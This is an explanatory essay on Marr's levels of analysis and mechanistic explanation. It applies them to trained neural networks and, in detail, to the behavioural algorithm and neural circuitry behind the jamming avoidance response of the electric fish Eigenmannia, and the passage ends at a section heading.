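# From behaviour to algorithm to circuit: computational and mechanistic explanation in brains and neural networks

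## What it means to explain a behaviour at different levels

A scientist can explain how an animal or a machine does something by describing the task it performs, the procedure it follows, or the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists call these levels of explanation, and much brain research involves moving from one to another. A researcher watches what an animal does, works out a procedure that would produce that behaviour, and then looks for the neurons that carry out each step. People who study artificial neural networks, the technology behind systems such as ChatGPT, now have to do the same for machines whose procedures nobody wrote.

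The most familiar version of the levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished a computational, an algorithmic and an implementational level. Other writers make similar distinctions under other names, and *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) lists "semantic, syntactic and physical" and "content, form and medium" among them. The scheme grew out of work on flies. Tomaso Poggio, who developed it with Marr, recalled that he and Werner Reichardt had divided their analysis of the fly's visual system into cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Marr and Poggio's early paper *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* had four levels because it separated the mechanisms that run an algorithm from the hardware underneath them. The change from behaviour to computation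 mattered most, because a computation is a claim about which problem an observed behaviour solves, and the observer can get that wrong.

### Marr's three levels

Marr's example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. Explaining it at the computational level means saying what it computes and why. The register adds, taking a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total stays the same if the goods reach the cashier in a different order, or if the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund cancels its price. These expectations correspond to the mathematical rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses.

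Marr held that these rules define addition uniquely, which is slightly too strong. Taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes of two prices also satisfies all of them, but gives a total of $1.26 for two one-dollar items. Requiring two of the same item to cost twice as much as one rules out this operation. That missing requirement is easy to supply because everyone already knows the answer is addition. With an unfamiliar brain, several functions can satisfy a list of sensible constraints, and nobody may notice.

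The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to solve the problem. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. The number thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easier to see than others. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals, and powers of two in binary.

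An algorithm is a definite series of steps that turns the input representation into the output representation, and it depends heavily on the notation. To add 37 and 25 in Arabic numerals, the procedure taught in school starts on the right (7 + 5 = 12), writes 2, carries 1, and moves to the next column (3 + 2 + 1 = 6), for a total of 62. The same column-by-column procedure works in binary, where 100101 plus 011001 gives 111110. Roman numerals allow a different procedure, which is to pool the letters of XXXVII and XXV, exchange five Xs for an L and two Vs for an X, and read off LXII.

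Different algorithms can use the same notation. A register could add 25 to 37 by starting at 37 and counting up by one twenty-five times to reach 62. It would give the same totals as the carrying machine on every bill, so we couldn't distinguish the two from correct totals alone. We could distinguish them by their timing, because counting takes longer as the second number grows, whereas carrying takes longer only when the numbers have more digits. Their mistakes would also differ, since dropping a carry from the units column makes the total wrong by ten, while skipping a count makes it wrong by one.

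Behaviour can reveal an algorithm because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. He and Poggio applied this to their own work on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the matching algorithm they had published in 1976, and similar evidence favoured something close to the one they published in 1979. Their account of the problem these algorithms solve did not change.

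An implementational explanation identifies the physical parts that carry out the steps. In a modern cash register, these are transistors and wires. A child who adds with pencil and paper, right to left, carrying when necessary, may follow the same algorithm with entirely different parts. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Marr also gives the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to run a standard algorithm that never loses at tic-tac-toe.

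In a brain the parts are neurons, and a neural circuit is a set of connected neurons that together perform an operation. This kind of hardware suits some algorithms better than others. Marr estimated that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer of his day had roughly as many connections as logic gates. Brains can therefore use algorithms that run a great many steps in parallel.

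Marr described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and philosophers and neuroscientists still dispute how loosely. He thought that some phenomena belong mainly to one level. The afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb, for example, is a matter of physical mechanism. Mechanism is only part of the explanation for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain must have two stable states, but the drawing also has two equally plausible interpretations in three dimensions. Marr gave the computational level priority. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

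Many of Marr's readers keep the "what" of the computational level and drop the "why", as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain. They illustrate the loss with a group of brainstem cells that helps to hold the eyes in position. These cells receive signals that encode how fast the eye is moving and send out signals that encode where it should be. Mathematically they integrate, that is, they add up velocity over time:

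E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds

where E is eye position and v is eye velocity. To name the function is to give the "what". The "why" comes from outside the brain, because the position of a real eye is also the running sum of its velocity. A circuit that multiplied or took exponentials would send the eye to the wrong place. The match between the two helped theorists to discover the function as well as to justify it. Bechtel and Shagrir add that Marr was too optimistic in thinking the environment always offers such an obvious clue.

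### Wholes and their parts

Neuroscientists also use "level" in a sense where each lower level consists of the working parts of the things above it. A brain contains circuits, circuits contain neurons, and neurons contain ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. A mechanistic explanation shows how such parts produce a phenomenon through their organisation and activities, and it often spans several levels. The explanation of spatial memory, for instance, covers whole memory systems, the organisation of particular groups of cells, changes at the synapses between neurons, and the flow of ions across membranes.

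In *Levels*, the philosopher Craver distinguishes the two uses of "level" by what items each ranks and by what relation. Levels of mechanism rank many things, related as part to whole, while Marr's levels are three descriptions of one thing, the entire system. A transistor is a part of the cash register, but the carrying procedure is not a part of addition in that sense, nor is it smaller than addition. In Craver's terms, the transistors realise the carrying procedure; they do not cause it in the way a key press causes a digit to appear.

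What a device computes also depends on its context. Craver points out that a device that subtracts can also divide if its inputs are logarithms, because log a − log b = log (a/b). An engineer who opened the case would find the same parts and steps either way, so she would have to find out what the inputs stand for to learn whether the device is subtracting or dividing.

The two kinds of level are distinct, and Marr's questions apply to each part of a system as well as to the whole. A binary register, for example, typically contains a unit that handles a single column, taking two digits and a carry and returning one digit and a new carry. One can ask what this unit computes, by which steps, and with which transistors, and the answers differ from those for the whole register, which totals a bill. A neuroscientist who reports that she has gone "down a level" may mean that she has moved from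 a task to a procedure, or from a brain region to a cell. Finding cells that are active during a behaviour is progress of the second kind, and it can leave the procedure entirely unknown.

### Networks that nobody programmed

An artificial neural network makes that gap unusually plain. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A unit adds up the weighted signals that reach it and puts the sum through a fixed function f, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input:

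a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming signals, the w's are the weights and b is a constant offset. The designers choose the layout of the units and a training objective, which is a score for how well the network's outputs fit a set of examples. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps that tend to improve the score. A network trained on enough pairs of numbers with their totals may learn to add correctly. The people who trained it can then read every weight exactly, but they do not know whether it adds by carrying, by counting or by some unfamiliar method.

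Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to the largest such networks, which learn to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. They start from the computational level because people wrote the training objective. Knowing that objective is enough to predict some odd behaviour. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Thirty presumably appears more often than twenty-nine in ordinary text, so a network trained to predict text is more likely to produce it, even when the task is counting.

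Ku and colleagues count the units and weights as the implementation, although the same weights can run on different chips. They concede that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers with access to the weights can read every activation, replace any of them with another value, and see what the network then does. Most biologists have no comparable access to the systems they study. Outsiders who study a company's closed model have only its behaviour to go on, much like psychologists before there were instruments for looking into the brain.

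### Starting from the behaviour

Biologists rarely have that kind of access. Neuroethologists, who study how nervous systems produce natural behaviour, tend to choose their animals by the physiologist August Krogh's principle that many problems are most convenient to study in a particular species. Wagner, Egelhaaf and Carr (2024), in *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology*, cite the squid, whose giant nerve fibre is a millimetre across and has room for more than one electrode. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used that fibre to develop their quantitative account of the nerve impulse. Wagner and colleagues argue for studying specialists such as barn owls, which locate prey by sound, over species that laboratories favour because they are cheap, breed fast and suit genetic work. A specialist's brain tends to have larger and more orderly structures for the task at which it excels.

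In 1989 Walter Heiligenberg, who worked on weakly electric fish, described the order in which to study a behaviour. The researcher first finds a natural stimulus and the response it evokes, then varies the parts of the stimulus and their arrangement until the rules the brain uses to evaluate it become clear. Confidence in the rules grows as they correctly predict the animal's responses to new changes in the stimulus. The researcher turns to physiology and anatomy only after this, to find the neurons that implement the rules. Marr gave a reason for such an order when he urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from neural recordings before knowing what information the system needs to represent. Electric fish suit the method particularly well because one of their behaviours, the jamming avoidance response, survives in animals prepared for neural recording, so an experimenter can observe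 the response and record from a single cell at the same time.

The weak point of the method is the initial choice of behaviour. Marr, drawing on Reichardt and Poggio's experiments, wrote that vision controls a fly's flight through about five rigid, independent systems. Much of that experimental work used tethered flies. According to Wagner and colleagues, other neuroethologists objected that it covered only a small part of what flies do, and studies of free flight went on to describe males chasing females and hoverflies shadowing and circling their targets. A rule inferred from tethered insects may be accurate for them but fail to describe free flight. Partly for this reason, researchers now follow a less strict order of work. In *Computational neuroethology*, Daou and Caputi (2026) describe a cycle in which natural behaviour constrains a model, the model yields predictions, and the predictions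 guide new measurements. The model includes the shape of the animal's body and the physics of its signals from the start.

Heiligenberg used "computational" differently from Marr. He called the rules that behavioural experiments uncover "computational rules", and the electric-fish literature uses the word in the same way. In Marr's terms these rules make up an algorithm, since they specify how the fish reaches its answer. Marr's computational level covers the problem the fish has to solve and why it has to solve it. The fish must determine whether a neighbour's electric signal is faster or slower than its own, because a signal too close in frequency interferes with the fish's ability to sense its surroundings.

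## Inferring an algorithm from the behaviour of electric fish

*Eigenmannia*, a freshwater fish from South America, surrounds itself with an electric field of a few millivolts per centimetre. An organ produces the field by discharging at a steady rate, between 250 and 600 times a second depending on the individual. This signal is called the electric organ discharge (EOD). Nearby objects distort the field, and the fish locates obstacles and prey by sensing these distortions with receptors all over its skin. When two fish with nearly the same discharge frequency meet, they jam each other's electric sense, and each shifts its frequency away from the other's. This shift is called the jamming avoidance response (JAR).

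### The response and the problem behind it

Watanabe and Takeda (1963), in *The Change of Discharge Frequency by A.C. Stimulus in a Weak Electric Fish*, first described the response, in five fish from a Tokyo dealer. They placed each fish in a narrow trough of water, passed a weak alternating current along it, usually for thirty seconds, and compared the fish's discharge with a standard oscillator. The discharge frequency of an undisturbed fish was steady. One fish swimming freely in its aquarium stayed between 320 and 321 hertz (cycles per second) for an hour. The fish in the trough did not respond to taps on the desk, changes of light or a moving magnet, but they did respond to a current whose frequency was close to their own. Their discharge frequency began to shift within about a second, levelled off after about ten seconds, and drifted back over about a minute once the current stopped.

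The direction of the shift depended on the frequency difference (Df), the neighbour's frequency minus the fish's own. The fish lowered its frequency when Df was positive and raised it when Df was negative. The response was barely recognisable once the two frequencies were more than about 10 Hz apart. Later experiments found that differences of 2 to 8 Hz in either direction drive the response best, and researchers still use this range to jam fish. *Tuning movement for sensing in an uncertain world* (2020), for example, used a computer to hold the jamming signal 5 Hz below the fish's own frequency.

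When Df was very close to zero, the response became unpredictable or failed. Watanabe and Takeda tested whether this was because the two signals were stuck in the wrong alignment. They triggered each stimulus pulse from the fish's own discharge, which kept Df at exactly zero, and varied the delay between the two. The fish did not respond at any delay, so no fixed alignment was enough and the signals had to drift past each other. They also mixed a weak current about 1 Hz above the fish's frequency with a current roughly six times stronger but 35 Hz above it. The fish responded just as it did to the weak current alone, so it was not simply reacting to the amount of foreign electricity in the water.

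When two similar signals combine, they drift in and out of step, and their sum grows and shrinks in a regular beat at a rate equal to the size of Df. A slow beat can mask an object moving past the fish, because the object also causes slow changes in the strength and timing of the signal at the skin. A fast beat does less harm because later stages of the sensory system largely filter it out. The response is useful because it moves the fish's frequency away from its neighbour's, which speeds up the beat.

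But the beat rate depends only on how far apart the two frequencies are. A fish at 500 Hz experiences four beats a second whether its neighbour is at 504 Hz or 496 Hz, and it has to lower its frequency in the first case and raise it in the second. It must therefore find the sign of Df from signals that have already mixed in the water.

Watanabe and Takeda suggested how the fish might do this, though they called the idea purely speculative. The fish might keep its discharge steady by monitoring the rate of impulses from its electroreceptors. A foreign signal of slightly higher frequency might raise that rate, as if the fish's own discharge had sped up, and the brain would correct the apparent error by slowing the discharge. This would explain both the steadiness of the discharge and the direction of the response, but it relies on a wrong assumption about the combined signal, as the arithmetic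 below shows.

### Silencing the fish

The pacemaker nucleus, a cluster of neurons in the fish's hindbrain, fires in synchrony and sends the electric organ one command for each discharge, so the brain already contains a signal at the fish's own frequency. The most obvious way to find the sign of Df would be to compare the neighbour's signal with the pacemaker's. This hypothesis was reasonable because some other electric fish send a copy of the discharge command to their sensory areas and use it to tell their own signals from those of others.

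Heiligenberg and his colleagues tested it with curare, a drug that silences the electric organ but leaves the pacemaker running. As Kawasaki (1996) describes in *Comparative Analysis of the Jamming Avoidance Response*, they replaced the fish's natural discharge with a signal that mimicked it, and added a second signal that mimicked a neighbour. They could then set the frequency of the fish's apparent discharge independently of its pacemaker, while still measuring the pacemaker's frequency.

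Suppose the pacemaker runs at 400 Hz, the substitute is at 410 Hz, and the imitation neighbour is at 405 Hz. If the fish compares the neighbour with its pacemaker, it should lower its frequency, because the neighbour is 5 Hz higher. But if it uses only the signals reaching its skin, it should raise its frequency, because the neighbour is 5 Hz below the substitute. In the experiments, the response followed the difference between the two external signals, whatever the pacemaker's frequency was. The fish does not use its pacemaker to find the sign of Df, so the mixture at the skin must contain all the information it needs.

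### The combined signal at one patch of skin

Take a single patch of skin, and let the fish's own signal there have an amplitude of 1 and a frequency f. The neighbour's signal has a smaller amplitude a and a frequency f + Df. The patch receives their sum:

s(t) = cos(2πft) + a cos(2π(f + Df)t)

One can picture each signal as a rotating arrow whose length is its amplitude. From the point of view of someone who rotates along with the fish's own arrow, that arrow stands still, and the neighbour's arrow, attached to its tip, turns Df times a second. It turns one way if the neighbour is higher and the other way if the neighbour is lower. The combined signal is the arrow from the base of the first to the tip of the second. Its length A and its angle φ, measured from the fish's own arrow, satisfy

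A² = 1 + 2a cos(2πDf t) + a²

tan φ = a sin(2πDf t) / (1 + a cos(2πDf t))

When a is small, these simplify to

amplitude ≈ 1 + a cos(2πDf t)

phase lead ≈ a sin(2πDf t)

The phase lead is how much earlier, in radians, the combined wave crosses zero than the fish's own signal alone. A negative value means that the combined wave lags.

Changing the sign of Df leaves the cosine unchanged and reverses the sine, so the amplitude rises and falls identically for a higher and a lower neighbour. Timing alone can't distinguish the two cases either, because a reversed sine wave looks the same as one that started half a beat later. Amplitude and timing together can. With a higher neighbour, the combined signal lags while its amplitude rises and leads while its amplitude falls, and with a lower neighbour the lag and lead are swapped.

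Consider a fish at 500 Hz that receives a neighbour's signal a tenth as strong as its own. One cycle of its discharge lasts 2 milliseconds. The largest phase shift is about 0.1 radian, which is 0.1/2π of a cycle, or about 32 microseconds. If the neighbour is 1 Hz away, a full beat takes one second:

| Time within the beat | Amplitude | Timing, neighbour at 501 Hz | Timing, neighbour at 499 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
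| 0 s | 1.10, at its peak | no shift | no shift |
| 0.25 s | about 1.00, falling | 32 µs early | 32 µs late |
| 0.50 s | 0.90, at its lowest | no shift | no shift |
| 0.75 s | about 1.00, rising | 32 µs late | 32 µs early |

These small changes are also gradual. The timing shifts by at most about 0.4 microseconds from one discharge to the next, so the fish has to follow the signal over much of the beat.

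Plotting amplitude upwards and lateness to the right turns the pattern into a circle. For the 501 Hz neighbour, the point starts at the top, moves left as the signal becomes early, passes through the bottom and returns on the right, so it travels counterclockwise. For the 499 Hz neighbour, it travels clockwise. Kawasaki shows the same two directions of rotation, with amplitude on the vertical axis and phase on the horizontal one. Plotting earliness to the right instead would reverse both directions, but once the axes are fixed, the direction of rotation gives the sign of Df.

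The same arithmetic undermines Watanabe and Takeda's guess. As long as the neighbour's signal is the weaker of the two at a patch of skin, it shifts the zero crossings of the combined wave back and forth but doesn't change the number of cycles. The combined wave completes 500 cycles in one second whether the neighbour is at 501 Hz or 499 Hz. A receptor that fires once per cycle would therefore produce the same number of impulses in both cases, as would one whose firing rate follows the amplitude, because the amplitude is also the same.

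The pairing of amplitude and timing changes contains the sign of Df, but the fish might not use it. To find out, Heiligenberg's group generated these changes by computer and applied them to curarised fish in chosen combinations, many of which never occur in nature. A rise in amplitude at one area of skin could make the fish raise or lower its frequency, depending on the relative timing of the signal there at that moment, and so could a fall. This excludes any rule in which a given change of amplitude always shifts the frequency in the same direction.

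### Measuring time without a clock

The timings in the table are relative to the fish's own signal before the neighbour's signal mixes with it. The pacemaker would be an ideal reference, but the fish does not use it. The fish's receptors detect only the mixture, and the neighbour's signal shifts the timing of the signal that the fish would need as its clock.

The geometry of the two fields provides a way around this. The fish's own field originates inside its body and spreads outwards, so it stimulates the skin more or less evenly. The neighbour's field comes from outside and runs roughly parallel across the fish. Because electroreceptors respond to current flowing perpendicular to the skin, a patch that faces the neighbour's field squarely picks up more of it than a patch lying along it. Two areas A and B therefore have different levels of contamination, a_A and a_B, and the timing of A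 relative to B varies as

lead of A over B ≈ (a_A − a_B) sin(2πDf t)

If the fish relies on this comparison, then removing timing differences between areas should abolish the response, even if the timing still varies in unison across the body. Experimenters tested this in curarised fish by stimulating parts of the body separately, and found no jamming avoidance unless the timing difference between at least some areas varied. A fish with any internal clock good enough to measure each area on its own would still have avoided jamming, so this result rules out internal references more generally than the pacemaker experiment did.

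Comparing areas has a serious drawback, because an area gives the right sign for Df only if it is more contaminated than the area it is compared with. Suppose a_A is 0.10 and a_B is 0.04. At 500 Hz, the timing of A relative to B then swings by about 19 microseconds each way, and combining it with A's amplitude gives the right sign. The timing of B relative to A has the opposite sign, but B's amplitude rises and falls in step with A's, so combining B's timing and amplitude gives the wrong sign. If the neighbour turns or swims round so that B becomes the more contaminated area, the two areas exchange roles. No single area is reliable, yet Kawasaki notes that the whole fish shifts in the correct direction regardless of the orientation of the neighbour's field.

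The fish avoids the error by giving more weight to areas where the amplitude varies more. A simplified calculation shows why this works. Let each area's contribution be the rate at which its amplitude changes multiplied by its lead over the other area, with positive contributions raising the fish's frequency and negative ones lowering it. The rate of change of the amplitude at A is −2πDf a_A sin(2πDf t). Multiplying by the lead and averaging over a beat, where the squared sine averages one half, gives

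contribution of A = −πDf a_A(a_A − a_B)

contribution of B = −πDf a_B(a_B − a_A)

sum = −πDf (a_A − a_B)²

A square cannot be negative, so the sum always has the opposite sign to Df. The fish therefore lowers its frequency when its neighbour's is higher and raises it when its neighbour's is lower, whichever of the two areas the neighbour affects more. With the numbers above, and leaving out the common factor −πDf, A contributes 0.0060 and B contributes −0.0024. The contribution with the wrong sign reduces the size of the sum but cannot reverse its sign.

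Experiments on separate areas of skin support this. The less contaminated member of a pair produced a smaller shift, in the opposite direction to its partner's. When the experimenters stimulated distant parts of the body at the same time, the effects on the pacemaker added up almost linearly. Other operations in which timing controls the effect of an amplitude change could produce the same behaviour, so the experiments did not establish that the fish literally multiplies. Multiplication is a convenient choice because it keeps the algebra short.

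The sum also vanishes when a_A equals a_B, as happens when the substitute discharge and the imitation neighbour come from the same pair of electrodes. The fish did not respond normally to two pure sine waves delivered this way, but they could respond correctly if the substitute contained higher harmonics, the extra components that give a natural discharge its particular waveform. *Eigenmannia* thus seems to have a second method for finding the sign of Df, based on the shape of the wave. The rule worked out here depends on geometry, and the fish may use the waveform method under other conditions.

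When the substitute signal's field did not resemble a natural one, a strong enough imitation neighbour sometimes made the fish shift its frequency the wrong way, towards the neighbour's. Heiligenberg and his colleagues proposed that the fish responds correctly to the extent that its own signal dominates at most of its receptors. Where the foreign signal is stronger, the two signals exchange roles in the equations above and the sign of Df reverses. On this account, the fish does not need to identify its own discharge, or to work out the two frequencies and subtract one from the other. The experiments remove the need to suppose that the brain represents the two frequencies, though they do not prove that it never does.

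### The algorithm and the course of the response

Together, these results give the following procedure:

1. At each area of skin, register the amplitude of the combined signal and the time at which it crosses zero.
2. Determine whether the amplitude is rising or falling.
3. Compare the timing with that at other areas, and determine whether this area leads or lags.
4. If the amplitude rises with a lag or falls with a lead, push the discharge frequency down. If it rises with a lead or falls with a lag, push the frequency up.
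5. Weight each push by the size of the local change in amplitude, and add the results from the whole body.
6. Shift the pacemaker in the direction of the total.

Researchers worked out these steps from behavioural experiments alone, before anyone had matched them to particular neurons. The steps give the direction of the frequency shift, but not its size or speed, where the fish's frequency settles, or what the fish does when Df is near zero. The simplified product above grows in proportion to Df, whereas the real response is strongest when Df is between 2 and 8 Hz and fades at larger values.

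The region near zero is awkward to study because the fish keeps leaving it. In 2013 a team of engineers and biologists held it there by means of feedback. A computer measured the fish's frequency continuously and adjusted the stimulus to match. Let y be the fish's frequency and u the stimulus frequency, both measured from the fish's resting frequency. To hold the fish at rest, the computer set u = 2y. If the fish drifted up by 1 Hz, the stimulus moved up by 2 Hz and was then 1 Hz above the fish, which drove the fish back down. By asking the fish to follow various moving targets in this way, the team could measure its response to small differences and fit a model:

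τ dy/dt = −y(t) + e(y(t − T) − u(t − T))

The first term on the right is the tendency to return to the resting frequency. The second, e, is the escape from the stimulus, which depends on how far the fish's frequency is above the stimulus frequency, or minus Df. The fitted time constant τ was about 4.2 seconds and the delay T about 57 milliseconds. When the difference between the two frequencies was near zero, the escape term was about 1.58 times that difference. Because this factor is greater than 1, escape outweighs return when the stimulus is at the resting frequency and the fish's frequency departs slightly from it. With these values, the departure grows by a factor of about 2.7 every seven seconds. At larger differences the escape term stops growing, so the tendency to return eventually balances it and the frequency settles.

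The team measured the escape term at those larger differences by keeping the stimulus frequency at a fixed offset from the fish's own and recording where the fish's frequency settled. They tested only two fish, whose curves were similar near zero but differed further out, and they excluded three trials in which a fish's frequency had moved towards that of the stimulus. There is therefore much less evidence for the shape of the curve than for the behaviour near zero, which was measured in five other fish.

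Even so, the model made a testable prediction. For one of the two fish, a stimulus rising slowly from far below should push the fish's frequency up and keep it above the stimulus until the stimulus reached about 3.7 Hz above the resting frequency. The fish's frequency should then drop abruptly below the stimulus. A falling stimulus should cause the opposite jump at about 2.2 Hz below rest. Slow sweeps in both directions produced the jumps, although the jump during the falling sweep came later than the model predicted. Between the two jump points, whether the fish's frequency is above or below the stimulus depends on whether the stimulus is rising or falling.

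Watanabe and Takeda had recorded such a jump fifty years earlier. They "chased" a fish by repeatedly lowering the frequency of a stimulus that was just above the fish's own, and the fish lowered its frequency until it was about 6.5 Hz below its resting level. When they lowered the stimulus further, the fish raised its frequency past that of the stimulus and quickly returned to its starting frequency. The numbered steps hold before and after such a crossing, but could not have been used to predict when it would happen.

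All of these measurements come from fish in troughs, tubes or small chambers that restricted their movement. When fish swim freely, the strength of the signals they receive from one another changes constantly, which the 2013 model did not include. Wild fish also do not always separate their frequencies as the laboratory results would suggest. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* (2020), a field study of *Eigenmannia*, describes fish in both cave and surface habitats that unexpectedly kept small frequency differences for sustained periods.

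## Finding the steps of the algorithm in the fish's brain

If *Eigenmannia* follows the procedure that its behaviour suggests, its brain should contain neurons that carry out each step. Heiligenberg's group and several collaborators searched for these neurons through the 1980s. They recorded from single cells in fish that were paralysed with curare but whose pacemakers still shifted away from the frequency of an imitation neighbour, and they found candidates for every step.

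| Step | Structure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Register amplitude and timing | P-type and T-type receptors in the skin | Recordings from single nerve fibres |
| Detect rises and falls in amplitude | E-units and I-units in the hindbrain | Recordings; electron microscopy of synapses |
| Make the timing more precise | Spherical cells in the hindbrain | Recordings; electron microscopy of synapses |
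| Compare timing between areas of skin | Small cells in layer 6 of the torus semicircularis, in the midbrain | Recordings; electron microscopy of synapses |
| Combine amplitude changes with timing differences | Sign-selective cells in deeper layers of the torus and in the tectum | Recordings; connections inferred from the responses |
| Add up the results from the whole body | Nucleus electrosensorius, in the forebrain | Recordings; convergence inferred from the responses; stimulation and lesions |
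| Raise or lower the pacemaker's frequency | Prepacemaker nucleus and sublemniscal prepacemaker nucleus | Stimulation and lesions; recordings from the prepacemaker nucleus |

### From the skin to the hindbrain

The fish's skin has two classes of receptor tuned to its own discharge frequency. P-type receptors fire on only some cycles of the discharge, and more often when the local amplitude rises. T-type receptors fire once per cycle, at a fixed delay after the signal crosses zero. Heiligenberg's group recorded from single nerve fibres of both types and averaged the results over 25 beats. When they plotted the firing rate of a P fibre against the difference in timing between T fibres at two places, the points formed a loop that turned in the same direction as the circle for the signal itself, so the nerve impulses preserve the sign of Df.

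Both types of fibre run to the electrosensory lateral line lobe, a hindbrain structure in which neighbouring cells receive signals from neighbouring patches of skin. P fibres excite one group of cells there, the E-units, directly. They reach another group, the I-units, through inhibitory neurons that reverse the effect, so E-units fire when the amplitude rises and I-units fire when it falls. A P fibre responds partly to the level of the amplitude and partly to changes in it, so it fires strongly at a sudden rise and then partly settles back. E-units and I-units respond little to the level. They also retain almost no information about timing. P fibres tend to fire at a certain point in the discharge cycle, but I-units in particular are almost equally likely to fire at any point.

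The timing pathway has to be very precise. In the earlier example, a neighbour's signal a tenth as strong as the fish's own shifted the timing by at most 32 microseconds. The timing of a single T fibre's impulses has a standard deviation of about 30 microseconds, so one impulse is a poor measure of a shift of that size. Several T fibres from the same patch converge on a spherical cell through electrical synapses. An impulse that arrives out of step with the others cannot trigger the spherical cell by itself.

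Carr, Heiligenberg and Rose (1986), in *A time-comparison circuit in the electric fish midbrain. I. Behavior and physiology*, found that the average jitter fell from 30 microseconds in the receptor fibres to 11 microseconds in the midbrain. If cells averaged inputs with independent errors, the jitter would shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, so this improvement would require about seven inputs, since (30/11)² is about 7.4. That is only a rough guide, because spherical cells reject outliers instead of taking a plain average. Carr and colleagues also found that the improvement corresponded to anatomical measures of how many cells converge.

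The lobe contains three maps of the body surface that receive the same P and T fibres. Cells in the lateral map have larger receptive fields (the areas of skin they respond to) than cells in the central-medial map, respond faster, and are more sensitive to small changes in amplitude. Later experiments showed that the lateral map does not affect jamming avoidance, and that it is both necessary and sufficient for a separate communication behaviour. A researcher who recorded only from this map would find cells that seem well suited to jamming avoidance but are not in the pathway that controls it.

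### Comparing one patch of skin with another

Spherical cells send their impulses to the torus semicircularis, a layered midbrain structure that corresponds to the inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in mammals. The sixth layer of the torus handles timing. A small cell in this layer receives signals from its own patch of skin through its dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives much of its input. A giant cell carries timing from a different patch and contacts the small cell's body. Giant cells branch widely across the layer, so several small cells that represent the same patch can each compare its timing with that of a different part of the body.

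A typical small cell fires more often when its patch leads the reference patch and less often when it lags. It fires irregularly, and its impulses no longer mark when the signal crossed zero. The cell thus converts a difference of a few microseconds between two inputs into a difference in firing rate, which later neurons can combine with amplitude without preserving microsecond timing. This also fits the behavioural evidence that the fish has no internal clock for timing each area separately.

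Electron microscopy of labelled cells supports much of this wiring. It is less certain that each small cell has a single reference patch. Researchers inferred this from the size of the giant cells' synapses, which seem too large for more than one to fit on a small cell.

### Combining amplitude and timing

Layers above and below the sixth receive amplitude signals from the E-units and I-units. Heiligenberg emphasised layers 5 and 7, while a summary in *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface for Active Electrolocation and Visual Sensing* lists layers 3, 5, 7 and 8. The maps in the different layers line up, so short vertical connections are enough to combine amplitude and timing signals from the same patch of skin.

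Deeper layers of the torus, and the neighbouring tectum, contain sign-selective neurons, which respond differently to positive and negative values of Df. Heiligenberg and Rose (1985), in *Phase and amplitude computations in the midbrain of an electric fish*, used electrodes inside individual midbrain cells to study the neurons that take part in the jamming avoidance response.

The earlier example of a fish at 500 Hz shows how such a neuron could work. With a neighbour at 501 Hz, a quarter of the way through the beat, the amplitude at the patch is falling and the signal's timing is early, so I-units fire along with small cells that respond best to a lead. Half a beat later, the amplitude is rising and the timing is late, so E-units fire along with small cells that respond best to a lag. A neuron that responds to I-units only during a lead and to E-units only during a lag will be active at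 both moments. If the neighbour is at 499 Hz instead, the neuron will be active at neither. A neuron with the opposite pairings will respond best to the neighbour at 499 Hz.

Heiligenberg's group called this arrangement gating because the timing input controls whether the amplitude input has an effect. It is one of the operations that the behavioural experiments could not distinguish from multiplication. Gating could also explain why areas where the amplitude changes more have more influence. A larger change would produce a stronger signal from the E-units or I-units, which would then pass through the gate.

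However, the group inferred these connections from the cells' responses. They varied amplitude and timing independently, recorded each cell's responses, and drew a circuit that would produce them. They had not seen the synapses at which timing was supposed to control amplitude. Another circuit, such as one in which amplitude inputs gate timing inputs, might give similar responses.

Labelling recorded cells provided some anatomical evidence. Rose and Heiligenberg (1985), in *Structure and function of electrosensory neurons in the torus semicircularis of Eigenmannia*, tested cells for sensitivity to amplitude and timing, and labelled them to examine their shapes. Earlier work with Golgi staining, which reveals the branching of whole neurons, had distinguished 48 types of cell in this part of the torus, and the labelled cells included about half of these types. Labelling shows which type of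 cell gave a particular response and which layers its branches enter. It does not identify the source of each input, which takes much slower work with an electron microscope.

Recordings also help explain why the response fades at larger frequency differences, which the behavioural rule does not predict. *Frequency-dependent PSP depression contributes to low-pass temporal filtering in Eigenmannia* attributes part of this fading to synapses that weaken under rapid, repeated use. Continuous beats of about 5 Hz lowered the fish's discharge frequency by a median of 4.7 Hz, while beats of 30 Hz lowered it by only 0.4 Hz. When the experimenters switched a 20 or 30 Hz stimulus on and off five times a second, the effect was about six times greater. The pauses presumably gave the synapses time to recover.

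### Why single cells can be wrong

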